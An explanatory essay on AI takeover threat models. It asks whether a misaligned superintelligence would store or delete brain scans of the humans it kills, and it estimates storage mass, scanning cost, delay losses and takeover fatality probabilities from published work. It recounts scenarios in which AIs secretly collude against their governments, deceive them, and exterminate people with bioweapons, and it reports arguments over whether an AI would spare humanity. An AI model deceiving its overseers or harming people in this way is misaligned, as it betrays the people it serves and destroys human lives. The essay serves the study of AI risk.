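# Would a misaligned AI store copies of humans or delete them?

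## What a stored copy of a person is, and the choice the AI would face

Writing on the dangers of advanced AI often asks whether an AI that seized control of the world would kill everyone. A narrower question is whether it would keep records of the people it killed that were detailed enough to bring them back. Without such records, neither the AI nor anyone else could reverse the deaths. People have debated this mostly in forum posts and comments, usually as a side issue in arguments about extinction.

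*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that kills people and stores scans of their brains. An American AI and a Chinese AI secretly agree on a common successor, Consensus-1, while their governments believe they are making peace. By early 2030, Consensus-1's robot factories fill the special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean. It builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then finds the humans too much of an impediment and releases a dozen biological weapons. These kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and put the copies into memory "for future study or revival". By 2035, the only remains of the earlier world are genomes and some brain scans in a memory bank.

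The AI in this story has almost no concern for people. Its goals come from those of an earlier system, Agent-4, which gives human preferences about as much weight as most humans give those of insects, and which likes research and the growth of knowledge. That interest in knowledge could explain the memory bank without any kindness toward people. The AI didn't have to create the memory bank, and its robots would have finished clearing the land sooner if they had skipped the scanning.

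### The AI and its goals

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers and humanity want. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Takeover means that misaligned AI gains effectively all power on Earth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, narrows the term by excluding cases where the AI acquires its power through deals with humans that it largely honours, and cases where digital successors of humans hold an appreciable share of power. In the remaining cases, people have almost nothing to bargain with, and the AI alone decides what happens to their records.

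An indifferent AI does not value humans for their own sake, but it bears them no ill will. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argues that such an AI would still destroy all life on Earth, because living things contain energy it could use for other things. But an indifferent AI could still have a use for people, just as a landowner who doesn't care about trees may keep a wood for its timber. Soares's argument is also about living bodies, which occupy land and need sunlight, so it does not apply unchanged to records of people.

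The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence helps an agent predict consequences and choose actions that get it what it wants, but better predictions don't determine which consequences it prefers. A superintelligence could therefore know exactly what a human life contains and still want only more research results or paperclips.

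Soares cites the orthogonality thesis to support his view that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A commenter under Greenblatt's post objected that the thesis describes which minds are possible and assigns no probabilities to them. The commenter argued that developers are trying to duplicate their own minds, not picking one at random. Another commenter replied that developers grow AIs through a process they do not fully understand, and steer only the outward behaviour. The objection seems right about the thesis itself. The thesis implies that even a very clever AI need not recognise the worth of people and save them, but how likely an AI is to end up with a particular goal depends on how its makers train it.

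### Four outcomes

A snapshot is a stored record of a person, detailed enough to restore that person as a running mind. A running copy is a snapshot that a computer is running, so that the person thinks and has experiences. An archive is a lasting collection of snapshots that are not running. Deletion means destroying or overwriting a snapshot, or never making one, since in either case nobody can restore the person.

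| Outcome | What remains | Does the person experience anything? | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People left alive | Living humans, on Earth or in shelters | Yes | Anything, including scanning or killing them later |
| Running copies | Snapshots that a computer is running | Yes, if brain emulation works | Pause the copies, or delete them |
| Archive | Snapshots at rest | No | Run them, keep waiting, or delete them |
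| Deletion | Nothing that could restore the person | No | Nothing |

These outcomes can coexist. An AI might shelter a few thousand people, scan a million more and delete the rest. It might also create substitutes for humans. *AI 2027* describes bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, that sit in offices and approve of everything they see. None of these creatures is a person who lived before, so the humans of that world are still archived. Soares similarly does not count an improved facsimile of humanity as a case of the AI sparing humanity.

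Published estimates of how many people would die do not separate people who are deleted from people who are stored or run as copies. Greenblatt guesses that about half of living people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but he counts people as dead if the AI scans and emulates them against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection. Some of the people he counts as dead might therefore exist as running or archived copies, so we can't infer from his estimate how likely deletion is.

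### Three grades of record

The easiest record of a person to store is their genome together with whatever they left behind, such as letters, photographs and recordings. Identical twins share a genome but are different people with different memories, so a genome alone could produce only a close relative of the dead person. Documents narrow down who that person could have been. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* lists this kind of reconstruction as a method of revival, under the name of indirect mind uploading or digital immortality. But many different minds could have written the same letters, so a reconstruction might fit all the evidence and still lack every memory the person never recorded.

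A wiring map, or connectome, shows which nerve cells in a brain connect to which. It captures far more of a person than any collection of documents, but it may leave out much of what the person remembers. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* locates the molecular basis of memory in changes to how cells regulate their genes (epigenetic changes), to the material between cells, and to synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. A wiring map shows that a junction exists but not how strongly it transmits. Biologists published the wiring map of a small roundworm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, but for decades afterwards they could not work out the animal's behaviour from the map alone. A superintelligence might infer the missing properties from the shapes of the cells, but it is not known whether it could do so well enough to recover one person's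 memories.

A full functional state adds the strength of the connections and the chemical condition of the cells, in enough detail for a computer to continue from where the brain stopped. It is the only one of these records that could clearly restore a particular person. It need not capture the brain's electrical activity at that moment, because surgeons sometimes cool a patient until measurable brain activity stops, and the patient can wake with memories intact. For the same reason, the robots in *AI 2027* could plausibly make useful scans of people who have just died, if they arrive before decay sets in. A frozen brain would also work if the freezing preserved the same detail, because the AI could scan it later.

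All of this assumes that brain emulation is possible, meaning that a machine that reproduced the relevant workings of a brain would think as that brain did. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Turchin and Chernyakov state that no method of reviving the dead is possible at present. Under this assumption, keeping a person requires storing the full functional state of their brain. An AI that stored every genome and every library but no such states would therefore have chosen deletion, even if it preserved a great deal of information about humanity.

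### Two ways a snapshot arises

In *AI 2027*, robots make the snapshots by scanning brains. Scanning takes machines, energy and, above all, time, which delays the AI's other plans. All of this, including the delay, is the capture cost. If the AI does nothing, it gets no archive, and it can only make one before the brains decay.

The AI's own computing can also produce snapshots. It may simulate people to predict how a general will react to an ultimatum, or how a crowd will respond to a rumour. It might also simulate the human past to estimate how often civilizations like this one produce AIs like itself, and so what kinds of alien AI it should expect to meet. A rough statistical model of voters contains no one. But if the AI finds that only a complete simulated mind predicts well enough, its memory holds a person's full functional state at every step of the calculation. The AI then already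 has a snapshot and only has to decide whether to erase it.

The simulated general is the AI's best reconstruction from outside evidence, so even a perfect snapshot of the simulation may be a poor record of the real man. A simulation also passes through an enormous number of states, perhaps for thousands of variants of the same person, so keeping everything could be a much larger task than keeping one record for each human who ever lived. An AI could reasonably save a few of these states and overwrite the others.

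### How the idea developed

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on life extension and global risks, made an early and unusually direct case for storage in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which he began in 2017. The text is addressed to AIs and offers around forty arguments for sparing humanity. In case the others fail, one passage advises an AI that must kill people to wait as long as it can and to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them and preserving the information almost forever. Turchin argues that the AI may later discover new uses for humans, and that matter and computation will probably be more plentiful in the distant future, so restoring people will use a smaller share of its resources. He also asks the AI to resurrect him personally from his digital traces, the weakest grade of record.

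Turchin estimated a roughly 1 percent chance that such messages would make an unsafe AI safer. But even without reading his argument for reversibility, a capable AI could work out that killing people without keeping a record of them closes off choices that a scan would leave open.

Storage came up again in 2023 in the exchange under Soares's post. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a very weak preference could decide the matter. Soares, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI would kill everyone, answered in part that he found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He didn't want to pursue the point, because his post was about an AI with no reason to care about people and he saw a few stored or rescued humans as a trivial part of what was at stake. The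 thread left the idea largely unexamined.

The dispute revived in 2025, when Greenblatt's notes appeared while forum members were arguing over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Commenters soon turned to storage, asking whether an AI would run its uploads or leave them paused, and whether a buyer would want living humans or untouched copies in stasis. The argument continued in 2026, when Levin published notes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* on what he called important disagreements with Greenblatt.

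### The decision rule

Turchin had also tried to express the AI's choice as a sum. He added up three benefits of preserving humans: pleasing whoever might be simulating the AI's world, other practical uses of people, and keeping acausal bargains, in which parties who never interact cooperate by predicting each other. He then subtracted the safety the AI would gain by removing humans permanently and the value of their atoms and habitat. He argued that the total would always be positive, but this is hard to check because he supports the benefits with little more than a guess that humans are worth at least 1 percent of everything the AI has.

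His sum concerns living people. For an archive both deductions change. Stored people need no farmland and cannot organise a revolt, so the AI loses only what the storage itself takes up, plus whatever new dangers come with holding the records. The rule becomes:

**Keep the archive if B > C + S + R**

B is the expected benefit of the archive, judged by the AI's own goals. It includes the value of knowledge, trade and caution about possible simulators, as well as any weak liking for humans, which Turchin left out because he wanted arguments that would work on an AI with any goal. C is the resources needed to capture the snapshots, and S is the matter, energy and upkeep needed to store them. Both C and S include what the AI could have gained by using the same resources on its next-best project. R is the added risk, for instance that a rival steals the records and uses them against the AI. C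 is close to zero for a person whom the AI has already simulated.

As Turchin observes of his own version of the argument, the AI would be comparing two very small quantities: the expected benefit of storing copies and the resources needed to store them. Pointing out that the benefit is far-fetched, or that the resources are negligible, therefore doesn't settle whether the AI would store them.

The AI must decide early whether to scan people, around the takeover, when it has the fewest resources and may lose the most from each week of delay. It can reconsider storage at any later date, when it has far more resources and the snapshots take up a smaller share of them. But the archive survives only if the AI chooses to keep it at every one of those later reviews.

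## What it would cost to make and keep the copies

The case for an archive relies on storage taking almost none of an AI's resources. This is true for an AI with industry across the solar system, which could store snapshots of everyone alive in roughly 130 kilograms of matter. But an AI in its first weeks of power might have no quick way to scan brains and nowhere to put the data, and the work could delay everything else it wanted to do.

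### How much data one person takes up

A brain scan begins as microscope images that record the brightness of each tiny cube, or voxel, of tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that imaging a human brain in cubes 10 nanometres wide would produce about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, that makes 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or 1,000 exabytes). The world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025, enough for six such scans. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) assumes cubes 18 nanometres wide and one byte per voxel, which gives 205.7 exabytes. Hard disks for that much data would have cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices.

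To restore a person, though, the AI needs the state of the brain, not pictures of it. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of nerve cells, which would bring one brain down to about 19 exabytes. Replacing the images with a list of cells and connections saves far more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human connectome would take between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes to store, depending on compression, and they would double or triple that for backups.

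In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated how much data a computer would have to keep track of. If nerve cells and their connections are enough, the total is 8 petabytes, based on eight bytes for each of about 10¹⁵ connections. If the computer also needs the amounts of a thousand kinds of protein and other molecules in every small compartment of every cell, the total rises to 10 exabytes. Tracking each molecule separately would take about 310 yottabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these numbers debatable.

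One petabyte per person is a convenient figure for calculation, but a low one. It leaves one byte for each connection in the roadmap's count, to record both where the connection leads and how strong it is. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show the structures inside cells. An AI might do the same, storing exabytes per person until it learned which data it could safely discard.

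### From bytes to kilograms

At 1 petabyte each, 8 billion people come to 8 yottabytes, or 6.4 × 10²⁵ bits. Suppose that a mature memory uses 100 carbon atoms for each bit. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so:

**6.4 × 10²⁵ bits × 100 atoms × 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg ≈ 130 kg**

No existing device stores data this densely in carbon, but DNA shows that it is chemically possible. One letter of DNA weighs about as much as 28 carbon atoms and can carry two bits, so single-stranded DNA could in theory hold up to about 455 exabytes per gram. At that density the archive would weigh about 18 kilograms. Working DNA stores hold around 2,000 times less per gram, because they contain many copies of each strand and use some letters for addresses and error correction. An archive stored this way would weigh about 35 tonnes and fit in one large truck.

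Turchin wrote that several milligrams of computational matter could store exabytes, which he considered enough to preserve the information about humans. The density is plausible, since DNA at its limit would hold an exabyte in about two milligrams. But an exabyte would hold only a thousand brains at a petabyte each. Several milligrams would hold everyone's genome, because people's genomes are nearly identical and the AI would need to record only the differences. Storing everyone's brain would take kilograms, millions of times more.

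The table repeats the calculation for other levels of detail, always with 100 carbon atoms per bit.

| What the AI keeps for each person | Source of the data estimate | Data per person | Mass for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome, strongest compression | Zanichelli and colleagues | 1 petabyte | 130 kg |
| Nerve cells and connections, eight bytes per connection | Future of Humanity Institute | 8 petabytes | 1 tonne |
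| Amounts of proteins and other molecules in each compartment | Future of Humanity Institute | 10 exabytes | 1,300 tonnes |
| Connectome, weakest compression | Zanichelli and colleagues | 100 exabytes | 13,000 tonnes |
| Uncompressed images | Zanichelli and colleagues | 2.4 zettabytes | 310,000 tonnes |
| Every molecule separately | Future of Humanity Institute | 310 yottabytes | 40 billion tonnes |

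The mass in the last row is that of a rocky asteroid about three kilometres across, which is still less than living people would need. Turchin allowed 10 tonnes of space station for each person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone, and calculated that this was less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reachable solid matter in the solar system. So an AI could be badly wrong about how much detail a snapshot needs, and the archive would still use a negligible share of the matter available to it.

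The AI could instead use the same matter for computing. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second. If a living person needs 100 times their own weight in surroundings, they take up about eight tonnes of matter, which could perform nearly 10³⁹ operations a second. The commenter concluded that humans who had not been uploaded would not survive a takeover. A 130-kilogram archive of all 8 billion people would displace about a sixtieth as much computing as one living person, so this argument hardly applies to stored copies.

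### Upkeep and erasure

An archive that has to last for billions of years needs repair. Radiation and the random motion of atoms will flip some of the bits. An error-correcting code adds extra bits that let a computer work out which ones have changed. Even if the code took up half as much space as the data, it would add only 65 kilograms. A collision or a fire could destroy a whole store, so the AI would want several stores far apart, and it could rebuild any lost store from the others. Ten stores would weigh 1.3 tonnes, not counting the code. Suppose the AI inspects them once a century, and each has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed between inspections. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 10⁻²⁰. They may not be independent, because a war or a mistake by the AI could reach every store.

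Erasing the archive would also take little energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum for all 6.4 × 10²⁵ bits of the archive is about 200 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring half a litre of water to the boil. Hardware a million times less efficient would use about as much energy as five tonnes of oil contain. The AI could also melt the store instead of erasing it bit by bit.

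The energy needed to erase the archive therefore gives the AI no reason to keep it. Maintaining the archive would also take too little energy to be much of a reason for deleting it. Rewriting every bit once a century, again at a million times Landauer's limit, would draw about 60 watts on average, as much as an incandescent light bulb.

### Scanning by a young AI

Turchin's Young AI is a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. If such an AI took over, it would have to make its snapshots with something close to existing technology. To map a brain today, researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes at current speeds. A single machine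 would have to be about a hundred million times faster than one of these microscopes to do the same job in a day.

Those images would also leave out much of what the AI needs, because electron microscopes record little about the molecules that set the strength of a connection. Expansion microscopy might supply that information. It embeds the tissue in a gel that swells, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve individual connections, and it preserves chemical labels for particular proteins. Nobody has tried it on anything near the size of a human brain, and imaging thirty labels would multiply the raw data by thirty. A superintelligence could presumably design much better scanners, but building them would take up factories that could have made something else.

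Storage would also constrain an AI at this early stage. If each copy took 1 petabyte, all the world's digital storage in 2025 could have held copies of 16 million people, provided the AI first erased everything else. Enough hard disks for all 8 billion people would have cost about $88 trillion at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte. The AI could keep only a small sample of humanity in digital form until it could manufacture much denser memory.

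The AI could avoid both problems by preserving the brains and scanning them decades later. Eight billion brains weigh around 10 million tonnes, which is far more than the finished archive but very little by industrial standards. The AI would have to preserve them soon after death, however, and in *AI 2027* biological weapons kill most people within hours. If a brain stays usable for a day and one robot needs an hour to preserve it, the AI would need more than 300 million robots to preserve every brain. If it had a month, it would need about 11 million. An AI that wanted a complete archive would therefore do better to keep people alive until it was ready to preserve all their brains, or to preserve a few at a time.

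A misaligned AI may not be free to choose when it kills people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt treats killing during the takeover as a separate cause of death, because killing large numbers of people may make the takeover more likely to succeed. The AI has the fewest resources to spare for preserving people at that stage, so the first victims are the least likely to be copied, even if the AI later copies the survivors.

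### What a delay costs

Once the AI has good scanners and dense memory, the main drawback of copying humans is the time it takes. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of a probe's reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the loss at about 3 galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. The proportion is nearly the same for probes traveling at any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light.

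A day of delay then loses the AI about 5 parts in 10 trillion of the reachable universe, or some 800 million stars if a galaxy contains a hundred billion. Which number matters to the AI depends on whether it judges losses as a fraction of its resources or in absolute terms. Either way, the delay is a bigger loss than the storage, because one second of delay loses the AI thousands of stars, while the whole archive weighs about as much as two people.

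Ord himself sees little cause to rush. He points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of reaching the launch safely by the same amount. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI that is secure could spend months on scanning for quite a small benefit. But if humans or a rival could still defeat it, safety matters far more to it than speed. An extra one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for it as a five-year delay, so it would give up the archive to avoid even a tiny risk of that kind.

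In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi applied Ord's figures to the question of whether an AI would spare humanity. He argued that the AI's real loss might be the delay rather than the one planet. He also considered that aliens expanding towards Earth would take whatever the AI was too slow to claim. Since nobody has conquered Earth yet, he reasoned, the nearest of them are probably at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million.

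That is about 50 times Ord's proportion, and it may be somewhat too low. If the AI and the aliens both expand at nearly the speed of light and meet halfway, a year's delay moves the boundary half a light year closer to Earth, and the AI loses about 3 parts in 100 million of its territory. But with aliens this close, its territory would be only a few hundred galaxies, so it would lose one or two million stars a year, far less than Ord's 3 galaxies.

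The AI could keep expanding while it scans humans. Suppose its industry grows exponentially, and it diverts a fraction *f* of its investment to scanning for a time *t*. Growth slows by that fraction during the scanning, which leaves the industry behind schedule by about *f* × *t*. If scanning takes 1 percent of investment for 30 days, the delay is about seven hours. The AI loses about 250 million stars as a result, or less than 2 parts in 10 trillion of the reachable universe.

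Scanning people might not delay the launch at all. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would want to be sure it could control its successors before it sent probes to distant galaxies, since it might never be able to correct them. If the launch has to wait for research on that problem, the AI could use idle robots to scan people in the meantime. Scanning would delay the launch only if it took computers, energy or machines away from the work holding up the launch. An AI that was short of computing power for its research might therefore lose less time by preserving brains than by turning scans into compressed snapshots.

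These figures are for a patient AI. Greenblatt notes that an AI could care so much about the near future that a month's delay would lose it far more than one part in a million of its total value. An AI that valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.03 percent of its total value with each day of delay, hundreds of millions of times more than it would lose to receding galaxies. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a future it must wait for and more reason to accept a deal with humans. A race against other AIs could make the loss from each day of delay similarly large.

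### Uploads, shelters and a preserved Earth

Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping humanity by how much the AI would give up. Preserving the Earth would require the most, followed by sheltering living people while industry wrecks the planet, and then keeping people only as uploads. He gives some of these losses as fractions of the AI's long-run resources and others as delays. Ord's rate converts one into the other.

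| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads only | About one trillionth of resources, possibly less | About two days of delay |
| Living people in shelters | Probably under a month of delay, very likely under a year | Under 2 parts in 100 billion, or under 2 in 10 billion |
| The Earth, with much of the industry moved into space | Probably under a year of delay, almost certainly under three | Under 2 parts in 10 billion, or under 6 in 10 billion |

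Greenblatt had suggested elsewhere that keeping people alive would cost at most about a thousand times as much as making uploads. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* found this implausibly low. The commenter was comparing the cost of supporting living people for generations with that of keeping copies "on ice" and never running them. By mass, the gap is far more than a thousandfold, since Turchin's space station weighs nearly a trillion times as much as a 130-kilogram archive.

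Greenblatt replied that the comparison should be about delay rather than upkeep. Giving humans a whole star forever would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources, which is negligible compared with what it would lose from even a short delay. The main burden is the time needed either to build shelters and bring people in, or to round people up and scan them before they die. He thought both delays were small and comparable.

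The commenter accepted that the initial slowdown was what mattered, but doubted that it would be short, because an AI that used the Earth as raw material could expand sooner than one that had to start from the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt answered that the AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, pause only as long as it took to move people inside, and then carry on. On his account, preserving the Earth would delay the AI more than letting people live, because only preserving the Earth would require it to start from another planet.

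Greenblatt seems right that delay is what matters. If so, an archive has less of an advantage over living humans than its low weight suggests. Archiving people would delay the AI less than sheltering them only if it could scan them faster than it could house them. An AI with poor scanners might lose less time by building shelters. It could then scan the residents years later, when scanning would no longer hold anything up. By then, the archive would save it only the shelters' upkeep and whatever risk the living residents posed.

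### People the AI has already simulated

The AI would not need to scan people it has already simulated, only to store their data. About 8 billion living people could be scanned, but that number doesn't limit how many simulated people the AI could create, and two runs that start from the same moment can lead to different lives. The AI could also save any state of a run as a checkpoint and restart the person from it.

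If an AI kept a billion states for each of 8 billion simulated people, it could store one state for every two and a half seconds of an 80-year life, or a thousand states from each of a million versions of that life. At 1 petabyte per state, the archive would weigh about 1.3 × 10¹¹ kilograms, as much as a rocky asteroid half a kilometre across, or about one part in 20 billion of the asteroid belt. An AI with the resources of a whole solar system could spare that much material, but one at an earlier stage probably could not.

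The AI could save most of the space by storing only what changes between states. Very little of a brain's lasting structure changes in two and a half seconds. If one part in a million does, each new state adds a gigabyte instead of a petabyte. It would also help to store a complete state every so often, because recovering a late state would otherwise mean applying millions of small changes. With a complete state after every million steps, the archive shrinks from 130 million tonnes to about 260 tonnes.

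Recomputing states instead of storing them saves even more storage. A deterministic simulation gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. If it uses random numbers, a program can generate them all from one short number, the seed. The AI then needs to keep only the starting state, the seed, the program and a record of any outside inputs, and it can rerun the simulation to recover any later moment. A million versions of a life that share a starting state might differ only in their seeds, which take up a few dozen bytes each. If there are few outside inputs, the billion states per person fit into little more than the original 130 kilograms.

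Regenerating data instead of storing it takes computing time. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich used 27 processors to simulate a network of 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁵ connections, roughly the roadmap's figures for a human brain. The connections would not all have fit in memory, so his program regenerated each one whenever it was needed. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. A powerful AI would need much less time. If its simulations ran a million times faster than life, it could replay 80 years in about 42 minutes.

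*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes Izhikevich's method as ill suited to brain emulation. His program could regenerate the connections because a rule had produced them. A real person's connections reflect their genes and everything that has happened to them, so no short seed will reproduce them. The method therefore cannot shrink the snapshot of a scanned person, but it works for later states of a simulated person if the AI has kept the state from which the simulation began.

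The replay must also match the original exactly, since one wrong bit early on could lead to a different life. The AI would have to preserve the program, the order of the program's calculations and every outside input. It could then erase all the later states and still restore the people in them. If it later discarded the program as obsolete, it would lose every state it had planned to recompute.

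## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

Storing copies of humans would take almost none of an AI's resources and might delay the AI by only hours or days, so even a slight liking for people could justify doing so. The dispute is over whether a misaligned AI is likely to like people at all, whether a weak liking would make it give anything up, and whether that liking would be for the people who now exist.

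### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a slight concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare them. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from speed, because industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If events moved much faster, as Soares's institute expects, the delay would be hours or days.

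Christiano next argued from how minds spend their resources. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, and he argued that humanity would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of that, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting famous gods that most people are fairly sure do not exist.

He then argued that AIs will probably resemble humans in this respect. Minds form their preferences in a messy way, and few end up with one simple goal. There are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that built it, and Christiano knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that ruled them all out. If the gain from killing people is a billionth or less, even a tiny preference about people outweighs it.

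This doesn't imply that the AI would spare anyone, because a tiny preference against humans would be just as decisive. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent. He expected the deaths to come mainly from wars between AIs, weak AIs that kill to secure their victory, and AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival. He thought complete indifference was possible but less likely than any of these. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, agreed with nearly all of the comment.

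Christiano was writing about living people. His argument about small losses is stronger for stored people, and some of the dangers he described are less serious for them. For example, an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a giant data centre could do so and still keep the archive. War between AIs remains a serious danger, because an AI fighting an equally powerful one may be unable to spare robots for scanning people.

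In his reply, Soares accepted more of this than his post suggests, calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He and Christiano resumed the argument under another of Soares's 2023 posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which argues that an AI will not automatically value a diverse and flourishing universe. Christiano pointed out that humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting weak creatures that happen to exist. He did not see how anyone could be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind and give less than a trillionth. He added that humans evolved kindness without anyone aiming for it, so it could also appear in AIs whose developers fail at alignment.

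Christiano also argued that a mind with more separate preferences has more chances of having a kind one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, and each has a probability *p* of favouring existing weaker beings. The chance that at least one does is:

**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰**

The result is 63 percent if *p* is one in a thousand, but only 0.1 percent if *p* is one in a million. Messiness therefore helps only if kindness is not too rare among the preferences that training produces, and nobody knows how rare it is.

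Yudkowsky thinks even a slight concern for humans would be very rare in AIs. By Christiano's account, he traces human kindness to about ten accidents of human history, such as trading favours, living among relatives and using empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if ten separate causes each pushed humans towards kindness, other minds would probably have some such causes of their own. He found a different argument against AI kindness more persuasive, which is that evolution largely stopped shaping human motives once people became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable. If kindness were a handicap, this training would eventually remove it. But a preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources is hardly a handicap, so it might survive.

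### Greenblatt's estimates

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* turns this reasoning into probabilities. Greenblatt guessed that there was an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either from its own preferences or because outsiders would compensate it. He put the chance that a small motivation would fail to save people at 20 percent. The AI might be impatient or locked in a race with other AIs, or it might simply never get round to a priority so minor. Together these give:

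**0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68**

Greenblatt rounded this to 70 percent. He also saw a 30 percent chance that the AI would care enough about humans to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them, which would usually override impatience or competition. That lowered his estimate from 20 percent to about 15. Some AIs might also not want rapid industrial growth. With these adjustments, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

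He then added two other causes of death. An AI might have preferences that positively require killing people or changing them beyond recognition, which he thought had an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If expansion had not already caused extinction, he expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The total chance of extinction came to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases about 35 percent of people die, so the expected share of people killed is:

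**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51**

In the comments, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He attributed maybe 60 percent of his hope to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own preferences. He later gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive, though in another comment he had said roughly 50 percent. He gave a 75 percent chance that compensation would be enough of an incentive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent.

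If the AI's own concern and outside compensation were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent, close to Greenblatt's original 85 percent. Greenblatt agreed that they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans, then AIs are less likely to be kind and outsiders are less likely to be willing to compensate them. If the two overlapped completely, the chance would be only 75 percent, and his caveats about compensation would lower it further.

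Without compensation, the estimate for living people is 0.35 × 0.8, or 28 percent. The figure for an archive should be higher, because Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, a hundred times less than the ten-billionth behind his 35 percent. How much higher depends on how many AIs would give up a trillionth but not a ten-billionth. If most AIs either care a good deal or don't care at all, the lower threshold would raise the figure only slightly.

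Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and one commenter doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on it. But in the arithmetic, small changes in the 20 percent matter less than whether the AI cares at all.

### Peaches, apples and Arnault's $77

The strength of a preference is different from the share of resources spent on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the idea that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for us. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, will not send you $77, though that is about the same fraction of his $170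 billion fortune.

Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so rich people do spend small fractions of their wealth on others. One of them replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that there is no particular reason an AI would choose humanity. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that even if Arnault threw away $77 on each of many random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

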